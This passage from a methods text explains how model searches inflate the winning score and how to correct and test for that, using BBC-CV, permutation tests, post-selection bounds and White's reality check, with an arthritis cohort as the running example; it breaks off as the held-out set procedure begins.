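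Results from two recent studies are close to the values this formula gives. In *Interpretable machine learning–based prediction of 90-day mortality after endovascular treatment*, a study of stroke patients, a random forest had an AUC of 0.877 in cross-validation and 0.976 after the bootstrap correction, and the formula gives 0.983. In *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers*, the corresponding AUCs were 0.950 and 0.989, and the formula gives 0.993. The myeloma researchers recognised the problem and used the results from a held-out set as their main estimate.

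Coley and colleagues checked the correction against later patients, using a random forest trained on 9.6 million mental health visits to predict suicide within 90 days. The bootstrap gave an AUC of 0.88 and cross-validation gave 0.83, while the AUC on visits from later years was 0.81. The bootstrap's error was smaller than expected from the formula, probably because the researchers required at least 50,000 visits in each group at the end of a tree, which prevented the forest from memorising individuals.

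The problem has affected conclusions as well as scores. *Evidence of Inflated Prediction Performance*, a commentary on suicide research, reports that many of the studies in which machine learning outperformed traditional models had paired random forests with this bootstrap. With proper validation, it found no advantage over linear models. In *Machine learning v. traditional regression models predicting treatment outcomes for binge-eating disorder*, the same pairing beat every other combination, and the researchers concluded that its lead was probably inflated.

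The bootstrap also fails to account for lucky choices in the search if the team chooses its settings once and keeps them fixed in every sample. *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures* acknowledges this and calls its optimism estimate a lower bound. Rerunning the search in every bootstrap sample creates a new problem, because copies of one patient can end up in both the training and test parts of the inner cross-validation unless the program keeps them together.

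## Correcting the winner's score without retraining

Nested cross-validation of the full arthritis search would take about 58 days, and almost all the models it trained would be used only to correct the winner's score. Several methods estimate the correction from results the ordinary search has already produced, so most need no further training.

### Comparing the winner with the best configuration in each fold

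The earliest of these methods comes from Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A Bias Correction for the Minimum Error Rate in Cross-Validation*. Ordinary cross-validation gives every configuration an error rate eₖ in each fold k. With K folds, their estimate of the bias is

bias = (1/K) × Σₖ [eₖ(overall winner) − eₖ(best configuration in fold k)].

The team adds the estimated bias to the winner's cross-validated error. Suppose the winner misclassifies 4, 6, 5, 7 and 3 patients in five folds of 20, an error of 25%. If the fewest errors by any configuration in each fold are 3, 4, 5, 5 and 3, or 20% overall, the estimated bias is 5 percentage points and the corrected error is 30%.

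Choosing the best configuration in each fold imitates the whole search on a small scale. That configuration owes part of its score to luck with the fold's patients, whereas the overall winner was chosen mostly on other patients. The imitation is imperfect in two ways. The fold also helped to choose the overall winner, which lowers the estimated bias. A fold also has far fewer patients than the cohort, so luck affects its best score more, which raises the estimate.

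In one test, Tibshirani and Tibshirani used gene activity in 128 tissue samples, 40 of them from tumours of the central nervous system. They chose the winner using half the samples and tested it on the rest. Its cross-validated error was 4.7%, which the correction raised to 7.4%. Its error on the other half was 8%. Over 100 repeats, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error averaged 7.8%.

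The correction was less reliable in simulated cohorts of 40 samples with 1,000 features, where ten-fold cross-validation left only four samples in each fold:

| Classifier | Signal in the data? | Lowest cross-validated error | True error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | No | 38.4% | 50% | 51.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | No | 43.0% | 50% | 57.7% |
| Gradient boosting | No | 43.2% | 50% | 55.2% |
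| Shrunken centroids | Yes | 10.6% | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | 20.0% | 25.1% | 29.7% |
| Gradient boosting | Yes | 23.3% | 27.6% | 30.7% |

Using five folds of eight samples brought the corrected errors without signal down to 52.4% for nearest neighbours and 51.1% for gradient boosting.

The estimated bias cannot exceed the winner's error, because no configuration can make fewer than zero mistakes in a fold. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that if each fold contains one patient and the search is wide, each patient will probably be predicted correctly by at least one configuration, so the correction doubles the winner's error. An error of 70% would become an impossible 140%. They also point out that a winner with almost no errors receives almost no correction, however many configurations the team tried.

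The problem is worse with the AUC. Suppose there are ten folds, each with five responders and five non-responders. A configuration that ranks patients at random has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking a fold perfectly, so among many thousands of varied configurations, every fold will have some that rank it perfectly. The corrected AUC is then twice the winner's AUC minus 1, which turns 0.78 into 0.56 and 0.70 into 0.40, which is worse than chance. The method therefore suits searches with few configurations and large folds, which need correcting least.

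### Resampling the saved predictions

Tsamardinos and colleagues avoid small folds by working with all the patients' predictions at once. They call their method bootstrap bias corrected cross-validation, or BBC-CV. For the arthritis cohort, the steps are:

1. Run ordinary cross-validation for every configuration. Save each patient's prediction from the model that did not train on that patient, in a table with one row per patient and one column per configuration.
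2. Draw 100 rows at random with replacement. On average, about 63 patients appear at least once and 37 do not appear.
3. Score every configuration on the drawn rows, counting a patient twice if the patient was drawn twice, and choose a winner.
4. Score that winner on the patients who were not drawn.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and average the scores from step 4.

The average is the corrected score. The final model is still the configuration that scores best on the full table, refitted on all 100 patients.

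Here is one resample for eight patients and three configurations, scored by accuracy to keep the arithmetic short:

| Patient | A | B | C | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | right | 0 |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | 2 |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | 1 |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | 0 |
| 5 | right | right | right | 2 |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 |
| 7 | right | wrong | right | 0 |
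| 8 | right | right | wrong | 2 |

On the full table, A wins with six correct predictions out of eight, so the uncorrected accuracy is 75%. On the eight drawn rows, A gets six right, B seven and C four, so B wins this resample with 88%. Patients 1, 4 and 7 were not drawn. Of these three, B is right only about patient 4, so the program records 33%. A score from three patients is unreliable by itself, but the average over many resamples estimates how well a winner does on patients who were not used to choose it.

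The main fault of the optimism-corrected bootstrap is that it tests refitted models mostly on patients they were trained on. BBC-CV avoids this because it trains no new models, and each saved prediction comes from a model that was not trained on that patient.

Step 3 must use the same selection rule as the real search, so the arthritis team would choose the simplest configuration within one standard error of the best, as its protocol requires. If the team repeated its cross-validation with different splits, all of a patient's predictions must enter or leave the resample together, since a patient who is easy to classify in one repeat tends to be easy in the others. The AUC compares patients from different folds, whose predictions come from different models, so those predictions must be on the same scale.

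The 1,000 scores from step 4 also give a 95% confidence interval. The program sorts them and takes the 25th and 975th as the interval's limits.

### How the bootstrap compares with nesting

Tsamardinos and colleagues first tested the method on simulated tables of right and wrong predictions. They varied the number of patients from 20 to 1,000, the number of configurations from 50 to 2,000, and the configurations' average true accuracy from 60% to 90%. They simulated 500 tables for each of the 196 resulting settings.

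At an average true accuracy of 60%, the winner's uncorrected accuracy was up to 0.17 too high. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. BBC-CV estimates were 0.013 lower than the nested ones on average and 0.034 lower at worst, with 20 patients. The Tibshirani method still overestimated accuracy with 20 or 40 patients and underestimated it with 60 or more. Results were similar at the other average true accuracies.

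BBC-CV is slightly pessimistic, probably because it selects the winner in each resample using only about 63% of the patients. Selection based on fewer patients is noisier, so it tends to yield a somewhat worse configuration than selection based on the whole cohort.

They then drew 1,060 small datasets of 20 to 500 records from nine machine-learning competition datasets, which covered tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and classifying text. They searched 610 configurations on each small dataset and measured the winner's true AUC on records they had set aside. The experiment required more than 135 million models.

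Uncorrected scores were too high in datasets of up to 100 records. Both BBC-CV and nested cross-validation had low bias, though the bias varied between datasets. BBC-CV was usually a little pessimistic, but it was optimistic on one dataset at 40 records and on another at 60 to 100. Nested cross-validation also overestimated the AUC on two datasets at 40 records, by 0.033 and 0.031.

The intervals were too wide with 20 records and somewhat too wide with 100. One likely reason is that each resample scores the winner on only about a third of the records, so the scores vary more than a score from all the records would. Repeating the cross-validation with new splits narrowed the intervals and made them more accurate. Most of the benefit came from the first three or four repeats. At 500 records, the intervals often missed the true AUC on two datasets because the estimates were too low.

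Ten repeats of ordinary cross-validation train about as many models as one nested run. With 40 or more records, the repeats usually led to better final models than nesting did, because the choice of winner depended less on one split. Tsamardinos and colleagues therefore advise researchers to give up nested cross-validation and use the computing time for repeats. That is sensible for a large search, but a nested run of the 120 configurations in the arthritis protocol takes only ten minutes, and the protocol already includes five repeats, so the team has little reason to follow this advice.

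### Dropping weak configurations early

Saved predictions can also shorten the search. After each fold, the program resamples the predictions collected so far and compares every configuration with the current leader. If a configuration does worse than the leader in more than 99% of the resamples, the program stops training it.

With 500 records and ten folds, this rule typically cut the number of models by a factor of two to five. On one dataset the factor was close to ten, so nearly all configurations had been dropped after the first fold. Performance did not fall on five of the eight datasets tested at this size, and the largest average loss was 1.4%.

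Dropping configurations early worked less well in small cohorts, where the final model's performance fell by as much as 9%. With 100 records or fewer, the program usually dropped more than 95% of configurations within the first couple of folds, when it had between 2 and 20 predictions for each. Tsamardinos and colleagues therefore recommend collecting at least 50 predictions per configuration before dropping any. With 100 patients and ten folds, dropping can start only after the fifth fold, so it can reduce the training by at most half.

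### What a million configurations require

At four bytes per prediction, the table for 100 patients and a million configurations takes 400 MB, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. Five repeats would take 2 GB.

Scoring takes more computation. Each resample needs a million new AUCs, so 1,000 resamples need a billion. A general-purpose AUC function that takes half a millisecond per call would run for almost six days on one processor core. A faster program sorts the patients once per configuration, because resampling changes how often each patient counts but not their order. Each new AUC then takes a single pass through 100 patients. The whole job takes about 100 billion simple steps, which well-written code can finish in a few minutes. At 48 models a second, training the million configurations with five-fold cross-validation would already have taken 29 hours, and a nested run would add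 12 days.

Saving only the thousand highest-scoring configurations would undermine the correction. Each would have been selected partly because it was lucky with these 100 patients, including those left out of any given resample, so the corrected score would still contain much of that luck.

### The correction in an automated tool

JADBio applies BBC-CV to every search. In *Just Add Data*, Tsamardinos and colleagues, who include JADBio's developers, compared its estimates with those of other automated tools on 360 molecular datasets. They split each dataset in half, ran each tool on one half, tested its model on the other, and then swapped the halves.

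| Tool | Median overestimate of AUC | Average overestimate of AUC |
|---|---|---|
| auto-sklearn | 0.035 | 0.100 |
| GAMA | 0.024 | 0.080 |
| TPOT | 0.024 | 0.065 |
| JADBio, set to maximise performance | not significantly different from 0 | 0.018 |

Many of these tasks were easy, which left little room for a score to be too high. In the 196 runs where a plain random forest scored below 0.8 on the test half, the median overestimate by the three other tools ranged from 0.14 to 0.25. Part of that overestimate may be an artefact, because choosing runs by a low test score favours those whose test patients happened to be hard to classify, and every tool's estimate would look too high on them.

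The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the correction, because the tools run different searches. TPOT-MDR, a variant of TPOT for genetic data, reports uncorrected scores, yet its median bias was not significantly different from zero either. The developers of auto-sklearn and GAMA warn users to check the final model on separate data. A team that uses such a tool should find out whether the displayed score is corrected, because even JADBio shows both corrected and uncorrected scores.

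### Averaging over possible winners

Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix (2011), in *Correcting the optimally selected resampling-based error rate*, take a different approach. Another cohort of the same size might have produced a different winner, so they average the configurations' error rates, weighting each by its probability of winning:

corrected error = Σₖ P(configuration k wins) × error of configuration k.

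If three configurations have errors of 20%, 22% and 26% and win with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the corrected error is their weighted average, 21.8%. This average always lies between the lowest and highest error in the search. A nested estimate can fall outside that range in a small cohort, which Bernau and colleagues consider a weakness of nesting.

The formula assumes that a configuration's true error, when trained on this cohort, doesn't depend on which configuration wins. Bernau and colleagues give a counterexample in which one mislabelled patient badly distorts a support vector machine, raising its true error and making it less likely to win. They still expect the assumption to hold in most cases, especially when the pipeline selects features.

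Estimating the probabilities is harder. Bernau and colleagues assume that the configurations' error rates are jointly normal, although they accept that an average of right and wrong answers cannot be exactly normal. In tests on four cancer datasets, with real and random labels, the method was competitive with nested cross-validation and required much less computation. It later appeared in a journal as *Correcting the Optimal Resampling-Based Error Rate* (2013).

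Tsamardinos and colleagues cite a later comparison by Ding and colleagues, in which this correction was optimistic with 40 samples or fewer and pessimistic with more. Ding and colleagues preferred their own method, which extrapolates from the error at several smaller sample sizes, but it is slower and unstable in small cohorts. The weighted average also scales badly, since a million configurations have about half a trillion pairwise correlations. The bootstrap doesn't need to compute these, because resampling whole rows accounts for correlation automatically.

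### Combining models instead of choosing one

A team can also combine several configurations' predictions. In super learning, a second model takes the configurations' cross-validated predictions as inputs and learns how much weight to give each configuration. Those weights can fit chance patterns too. *Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning* (Mnich, Kitlas Golińska and colleagues, 2020) adapted BBC-CV by fitting the weights on the patients drawn in each bootstrap sample and testing the combination on the rest. With ten outer and ten inner folds, nested cross-validation would have required 110 runs of each basic classifier.

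They tested several ways of combining six classifiers, including simply choosing the best one. These are their AUCs for predicting the outcome of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, in 145 patients:

| Data | Best of six, uncorrected | Best of six, bootstrap | Best of six, nested | Plain average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA copy number | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Gene activity (microarray) | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
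| Gene activity (sequencing) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The two corrections agree closely, which supports BBC-CV because Mnich and colleagues did not invent it. Choosing the best of only six classifiers raised the apparent AUC by 0.02 to 0.04. The plain average requires no fitted weights or selection, so its score needed no correction. That score was at least as high as the best classifier's corrected score on all three datasets.

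Their artificial data show that a correction can also move a score further from the model's true performance. With 200 patients, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.822 before bootstrap correction and 0.797 after it, but the final model scored 0.851 on new data. Cross-validation had trained each model on 180 patients, while the final model was trained on all 200. With six candidates, training on fewer patients lowered the score more than choosing the best candidate raised it, and BBC-CV and nested cross-validation correct only for the effect of choosing.

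### Adjusting scores during the search

None of the corrections above changes which pipeline wins. Cattelani and Fortino (2023) also try to improve that choice in *Dual-stage optimizer for systematic overestimation adjustment applied to multi-objective genetic algorithms*. Their genetic algorithm looks for gene sets that predict cancer subtype or survival with as few genes as possible, so it returns a range of compromises between accuracy and number of genes.

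The method, called DOSA-MO, has three stages. First, the algorithm searches for gene sets inside each fold of a cross-validation, and the program records how much each set's score drops on the left-out patients. Second, a regression model learns to predict that drop from the original score, its standard deviation and the number of genes. Third, the algorithm searches the full cohort, subtracting the predicted drop from each candidate's score. A set of 50 genes with an unstable score might therefore rank below a set of five with a slightly lower but steadier one. Unlike the other corrections, this one requires extra searches.

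Cattelani and Fortino tested five regression models in eight set-ups with kidney and breast cancer data, two of which used a separate Swedish cohort for testing. Models based on decision trees gave the most accurate performance estimates but did not significantly improve the gene sets. Two other models improved the overall performance of the gene sets in seven of the eight set-ups. One of these subtracted the same typical drop from every score. Subtracting a constant cannot change the order of candidates on a single measure, so this model's success cannot come from ranking them better by accuracy.

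The method has another weakness, which Cattelani and Fortino call a "moving target". Once the scores are adjusted, the algorithm explores different gene sets from those the regression model was trained on, so the predicted drops may no longer be accurate. The final gene sets still need to be tested on other patients.

### What no correction can repair

Resampling cannot remove leakage that is already in the predictions. In Simon's pure-noise simulation, leaky gene selection usually produced models with no errors. A column of error-free predictions stays error-free when resampled, so BBC-CV would report perfect accuracy.

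The table must also contain every analysis that could have won. If the arthritis team tried three definitions of response but saved predictions for only one, the bootstrap cannot account for the luck involved in choosing among them. The team could include all three by storing each definition's outcomes beside its predictions and selecting the winner from all of them in every resample. The bootstrap cannot correct for an analysis that somebody ran by hand and did not save.

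When a search uses its own scores to choose later candidates, the patients left out of a resample have already influenced which candidates were tried. A genetic algorithm, for example, creates new candidates from earlier ones that did well on the whole cohort. Tsamardinos and colleagues tested BBC-CV on fixed lists of configurations, as did Mnich and colleagues, so their results may not carry over to guided searches. Nesting handles these searches correctly because it reruns them without the test patients.

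Finally, every corrected score estimates performance only on new patients from the same population. In *Just Add Data*, Tsamardinos and colleagues warn that their estimates no longer apply if a laboratory processes its samples differently or if some tumour subtypes are more common where doctors use the model. If the arthritis team's hospital mostly treats people with long-standing disease, resampling its 100 patients cannot show how the model would perform in a clinic for newly diagnosed patients.

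## Testing whether the winner beats chance or a simpler model

Even a corrected score is imprecise in a cohort of 100, so a team also needs to know whether luck alone could have produced its result, and whether its model improves on a simple one that doctors could already use. These questions need different methods:

| Question | Method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Are the measurements related to the outcome at all? | Permutation test of the highest score | Repeating the whole search on shuffled outcomes |
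| Which of many measurements or models show a real link? | Bonferroni correction or false discovery rate | A p-value for each one |
| How good is the chosen model at the very least? | Post-selection confidence bound | Separate patients |
| Does any configuration beat a simple clinical model? | White's reality check | Saved predictions from every configuration and the clinical model |

### A million tests at the 5% level

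A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as good as the observed one if there were no real effect. A team that tests a million configurations at the 5% level and reports the best will get false positives far too often unless it lowers the threshold.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing* that the chance of at least one of several events happening is never more than the sum of their separate chances. A million tests, each at a threshold of 0.05/1,000,000, therefore have at most a 5% chance of producing any false alarm.

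That threshold is 0.00000005, which corresponds to a standard normal score of 5.33. With 50 patients in each group, the AUC of a model with no signal has a standard error of 0.058, so a configuration needs an AUC of about 0.81 to pass. If the team had tested only one configuration, chosen in advance, 0.60 would have been enough. With 20 patients in each group, the required AUC is about 0.99. The normal approximation overstates the requirement in such a small cohort, but an exact calculation based on the possible orderings of the patients still gives 0.94.

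The Bonferroni correction limits false alarms however the configurations' scores are correlated, so it is too strict when they are strongly correlated. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, the best of a million signal-free configurations would exceed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.81 in only about one cohort in 4,000. A threshold of about 0.71 would be enough to limit false alarms to one cohort in 20. A winner with an AUC of 0.75 would pass this lower threshold but fail Bonferroni's.

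A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the m p-values and finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most i × 0.05/m. It then declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. In one of Hemerik's exercises, the p-values are 0.015, 0.025, 0.030, 0.200 and 0.720. Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.01, so it rejects none of the null hypotheses. Benjamini–Hochberg rejects three, because the third-smallest p-value, 0.030, equals its limit of 3 × 0.05/5.

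Controlling the false discovery rate suits a team that wants a list of promising blood markers and can tolerate a few false positives. It is less useful for judging the winner of a search. If the method flags 10,000 configurations, it limits the average share, over many cohorts, that are no better than chance, but this guarantee does not apply to the top configuration in particular. Because the configurations are scored on the same patients, their chance errors are correlated, and false discoveries tend to cluster, with none in most cohorts and thousands in a few. A configuration with a true AUC of 0.51 also counts as a correct discovery, although no doctor would use it.

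### Shuffling the outcomes and repeating the search

A permutation test can measure how high the best score goes by luck, without any formula for the correlations. For the arthritis cohort, the steps are:

1. Run the search and record the highest AUC.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the patients, leaving each patient's measurements unchanged.
3. Run the entire search again on the shuffled data, from filling gaps to choosing a winner, and record the highest AUC.
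4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffled searches that scored at least as high as the real one) / (1 + B).

Suppose the search of 120 configurations in the arthritis protocol gives a best AUC of 0.68, and 16 of 999 shuffled searches reach 0.68 or more. Then p = 17/1,000 = 0.017. The 0.68 needs no correction before the test, because each shuffled search also reports the best of 120 scores, which chance inflates in the same way.

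The added 1 represents the real data. If the predictors are unrelated to the outcome, the real assignment of outcomes is like any other random shuffle, so it belongs in the count. Without it, p could be zero, which Hemerik points out is not a valid p-value. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 0.001. A team needs at least 19 shuffles to reach 0.05.

The method works because a search produces at least one false alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, explains that controlling how often this happens by chance therefore controls the false-alarm rate across all the tests together. Correlated configurations give a lower maximum in the shuffled data, so the threshold falls automatically.

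Hemerik illustrates the gain with data on five cars, testing whether fuel economy is related to each of ten other characteristics. Five cars allow only 120 orderings. The smallest p-value is 1/60, which Bonferroni correction raises to 1/6, so no relationship is significant at the 10% level. The test based on the maximum finds two significant relationships at that level. The contrast would be greater in a search of a million configurations, where a Bonferroni-corrected permutation test would need about 20 million shuffles before any configuration could pass.

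Pope, Chopra and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Functional Coupling and Longitudinal Outcome Prediction in First-Episode Psychosis*. They tried to predict from brain scans how young people would fare 6 and 12 months after a first episode of psychosis. One of their three algorithms had 16 versions, each using 35 to 49 patients. They applied the same 1,000 shuffles to all 16 versions and kept the highest score from each shuffle. The most promising version had a p-value of 0.12 on its own and 0.84 after the correction. The correction covered only part of the search, because they tried 28 models in all and corrected each algorithm separately. This does not affect their conclusion, because no model was significant.

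Shuffling assumes that, if the predictors had no real link to the outcome, any patient could equally well have had any other patient's outcome. If two hospitals contributed patients and one has a higher response rate, the team should shuffle within each hospital. Otherwise, a model that only recognises the hospital could produce a small p-value.

### Why the shuffles must include the search

Shuffling the outcomes and retraining only the winning configuration makes the p-value too small, because the real score is the highest of many while each shuffled score comes from a single configuration. In the example above, only about one shuffle in 1,000 would reach 0.68, giving a p-value of about 0.001 instead of the correct 0.017.

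If the configurations' scores have a correlation of 0.8, about 30% of searches over 120 configurations would appear significant at the 5% level with this shortcut, even when the data contain no signal. With a million configurations, about 70% would. The same shortcut made all 16 of Hosseini and colleagues' tuned classifiers appear to beat chance on shuffled brain recordings.

Keeping only the settings fixed across shuffles is a milder version of the error. *A longitudinal study of changes in depressive symptoms and risk factors* shuffled the outcomes 1,000 times but reused settings already optimised on the real outcomes. By contrast, *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer's Disease, Frontotemporal Dementia* describes repeating the complete nested cross-validation, including feature selection and tuning, for each of 1,000 shuffles.

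### When a full rerun costs too much

At 48 models a second, 999 shuffles of the 120-configuration search would take about 17 hours. The same number of shuffles of a million-configuration search with five-fold cross-validation would take more than three years.

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer shuffles. *An explainable machine learning model based on multidimensional task-state electroencephalography* reran its full pipeline only 100 times, so its p-value cannot fall below 1/101, but that is enough for a test at the 5% level. A team can also fit a normal curve to the scores from a small number of reruns. If 50 shuffled searches have an average best AUC of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.053, a real score of 0.68 is about 2.1 standard deviations above that average, and p is roughly 0.02. This approximation is reasonable near the 5% level but unreliable for very small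 p-values.

Pope and colleagues instead saved time within each rerun. They averaged the real scores over 100 random splits of the patients, but for the slower algorithms they used only 50 or 20 splits per shuffle. Averages over fewer splits are noisier, so this probably made their test slightly stricter.

The fastest option is to shuffle the outcomes while keeping the saved predictions fixed, rescore every configuration, and record the highest score from each shuffle. No model needs retraining, so even a million configurations take only minutes. The test is valid if the models were trained on other patients, but it is approximate for cross-validated predictions. In that case, the shuffles leave out the variation from training, so the p-value can be too small. Retraining every configuration on a few dozen sets of shuffled outcomes would show whether the faster method produces too narrow a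 range of best scores.

Shrinking the search only for the shuffled data makes the comparison unfair, because it compares the best of a million configurations with the best of, say, a thousand.

### A small p-value does not correct the score

With p = 0.017, the arthritis team has fairly good evidence of a signal, but its AUC of 0.68 is still inflated. The shuffled searches average 0.57, which is 0.07 above the chance level of 0.5. Subtracting 0.07 from the team's result would usually overcorrect, because luck inflates the best score most when all configurations are equally good, as they are in shuffled data.

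Reporting a model only when its result is significant also inflates its score, even without a search. Suppose a team tests one configuration, chosen in advance, whose true AUC is 0.60. With 50 patients in each group, the observed AUC must be about 0.60 or higher to be significant, which happens in roughly half of all cohorts. In those cohorts, the observed AUC averages 0.64.

*What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show* (Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that a significant result can mean little for patients. The researchers selected ten genes that distinguish people with sepsis from healthy people, then tested the finished model on 53 people in another dataset, where its AUC was 1.000. They repeated the whole selection on 1,000 shuffles of the training labels, and none matched that AUC, so p was 0.001.

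But 12.5% of 2,000 randomly chosen sets of ten genes did just as well on the same test. Sepsis changes the activity of so many genes that almost any set can detect it. Age and sex alone gave an AUC of 0.884 in that dataset, because the two groups differed in both. Doctors need to distinguish sepsis from other critical illness, and on that task the AUC fell to 0.730. The model labelled 70 of 75 intensive care patients without infection as septic at the usual threshold of 0.5.

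### Confidence bounds for a model chosen from several

A lower confidence bound is more informative than a p-value because it gives a performance level that the model probably exceeds. An ordinary 95% bound assumes that the team chose the model before seeing the test scores. Westphal and Brannath, in *Evaluation of multiple prediction models*, propose taking several promising models to the final evaluation and adjusting for the number of models, which improves the chance of finding one that is good enough.

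Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, turned this idea into bounds that hold for all the evaluated models at once, and therefore for whichever one the team picks. The team sets some patients aside for evaluation, develops its models on the rest and shortlists some of them. It then resamples the evaluation patients thousands of times and scores every shortlisted model on each resample.

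Some models' scores vary more than others', so the program converts each score to its rank among that model's own resampled scores. It keeps the highest rank from each resample and uses the distribution of these highest ranks to set how strict the bound must be. It then gives more weight to patients whom the chosen model predicts badly, until the observed score would be barely plausible. The model's performance under those weights is the lower bound, and computing it requires no retraining.

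In an example with 698 breast tissue samples, Rink and Brannath kept 175 for evaluation:

| Models evaluated | Best accuracy | Lower bound, allowing for correlation | Lower bound, treating models as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 96.0% | 92.8% | 91.3% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |

Evaluating six similar models instead of one lowered the bound by only 0.1 percentage points. The larger shortlists did not produce a better model in this example, but they often did in simulations, especially in smaller samples.

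Rink and Brannath simulated 5,000 datasets for each setting, with evaluation sets of 50 or 100 people for accuracy and 100 or 150 for AUC. Their 95% bounds met or exceeded the intended coverage in most settings and were somewhat conservative in the simpler ones. The standard DeLong bounds for the AUC had clearly lower coverage than intended, even when only one model was evaluated.

The method assumes that the evaluation patients are independent, come from the same population and played no part in training the models or choosing the shortlist. It fails if the chosen model predicts everyone correctly, because reweighting the patients then doesn't change its score. *Confidence Limits for Prediction Performance* (Rink, 2025) proves that the coverage approaches the intended level as the sample grows, but this doesn't guarantee that level in very small samples. A quarter of the arthritis cohort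 would be only 25 patients, and with that few, the lower bound for an AUC of 0.70 would be about 0.52 even with a single model.

Rink also reports that nested cross-validation and the bootstrap correction of saved predictions, which estimate average performance, can fail to reflect how well the particular model a team has trained performs. The post-selection bound describes one finished model, but the score shown beside it is still inflated.

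*A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints* (2019) extends this approach to studies in which a model must reach targets for both sensitivity and specificity. If several models pass, the team can choose among them by other criteria, such as ease of interpretation. If none passes, the confirmatory study has failed. Under this framework, the team also uses simulation to decide how many models to evaluate, given the number of patients available.

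### Comparing the winner with a simple clinical model

Suppose doctors can already predict response from age, disease activity and C-reactive protein with a cross-validated AUC of 0.67, and the best of the 120 new configurations scores 0.72. Shuffling the outcomes cannot show whether the new configuration really improves on the clinical model, because shuffling also breaks the link between the clinical variables and response.

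White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, addressed the same problem in economics, where researchers test many forecasting models on the only history available. The reality check asks whether the best of many models truly beats a benchmark. Applied to the arthritis cohort, it works as follows:

1. Calculate each configuration's gain over the clinical model, and note the largest gain.
2. Resample the patients with replacement and recalculate every gain from the saved predictions.
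3. Subtract each configuration's original gain from its resampled gain, so that its gains average about zero, as if it were no better than the clinical model.
4. Record the largest of these differences.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and count how often the recorded value reaches the largest original gain.

If the best configuration leads the clinical model by at least 0.05 in 649 of 999 resamples, p is 0.65. This result would be unsurprising, because with a correlation of 0.8 between all the scores, the best of 120 configurations would lead an equally good clinical model by about 0.06 through luck alone.

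The reality check loses power when a search includes many poor configurations. Step 3 treats each one as if it were as good as the benchmark, so their noise raises the threshold even though they had no chance of winning. Hansen proposed a modified test in 2005 to reduce this problem, according to *on whites 2000 reality check* (2011), an online discussion of trading strategies. Resampling saved predictions also ignores the variation from retraining the models. *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions* (Corradi and Swanson, 2011) reviews versions that allow for estimation error in the models.

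### Why t-tests across folds find false differences

Many papers compare two models with a paired t-test on their scores from each fold of cross-validation. The test assumes that the scores are independent, but they aren't, because the training sets overlap. Running five-fold cross-validation ten times produces 50 scores from the same patients. The t-test's standard error shrinks as if there were ten times as much data, so with enough repeats almost any two models will differ significantly.

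Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues, in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, showed this on three brain-imaging datasets. The tasks were to identify Alzheimer's disease, autism and a child's sex. In each fold they trained one logistic regression and made two copies of it, adding random numbers to the coefficients of one and subtracting the same numbers from those of the other, so that neither copy had a built-in advantage. They repeated the comparison 100 times for each combination of the number of folds and repeats.

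In the data on children's sex, running cross-validation ten times instead of once raised the share of significant differences by 49 percentage points on average. Increasing the number of folds from 2 to 50 raised it by 7 points. Some of these differences may be real rather than false alarms, because the random numbers used can make one copy slightly better than the other. But repeating cross-validation on the same patients should not affect the conclusion this much.

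A corrected t-test, based on work by Nadeau and Bengio, allows for the overlap. The ordinary test divides the variance of the score differences by their number, J. The corrected test multiplies that variance by

1/J + (test patients / training patients).

For five-fold cross-validation repeated ten times, this factor is 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27 instead of 0.02, which makes the t-statistic 3.7 times smaller. Jafrasteh and colleagues found that the correction reduced the problem, but the results still depended on the numbers of folds and repeats.

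They also compared five real classifiers using 25 cross-validation set-ups and four statistical tests. On the Alzheimer's data, average accuracies ranged only from 78% to 80%, yet some combinations of set-up and test produced significant differences. The team should therefore specify one set-up and one test in its protocol.

If a team must rely on cross-validation in one dataset, Jafrasteh and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for accuracy or DeLong's test for AUC. Both tests pool the predictions and compare the models patient by patient, and their results depended less on the number of folds. They are designed for two models chosen in advance, so they do not account for a winner picked from 120. The arthritis team can avoid this problem by making a single comparison, between the clinical model's predictions and those from nested cross-validation of the whole search, using the same outer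 folds. The usual standard errors may still be somewhat too small.

Jafrasteh and colleagues also suggest deciding beforehand how large an improvement would matter. If two models have AUCs near 0.70 and the AUC estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference is about 0.033 in a cohort of 100. Detecting a true gain of 0.05 with 80% probability, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, would take about 340 patients.

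## Using a held-out set once, and what follows if it is reused

Nested cross-validation cannot repeat decisions that people made by hand, but a held-out set can account for them if the analysts never see its patients' data before the model is finished. The set becomes less trustworthy each time the analysts reuse it.

### The procedure

The arthritis team could hold out 30 of its 100 patients as follows:

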